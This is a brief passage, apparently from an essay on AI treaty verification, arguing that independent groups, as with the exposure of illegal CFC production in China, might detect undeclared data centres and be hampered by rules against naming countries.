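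States would probably quarrel over independent groups again too. A campaign group and foreign scientists exposed China's illegal production of CFCs, and outsiders might also be the first to notice an undeclared data centre. If an AI treaty's rules barred them from naming a country at its meetings, they would have to publish the evidence elsewhere and hope that a government took it up.
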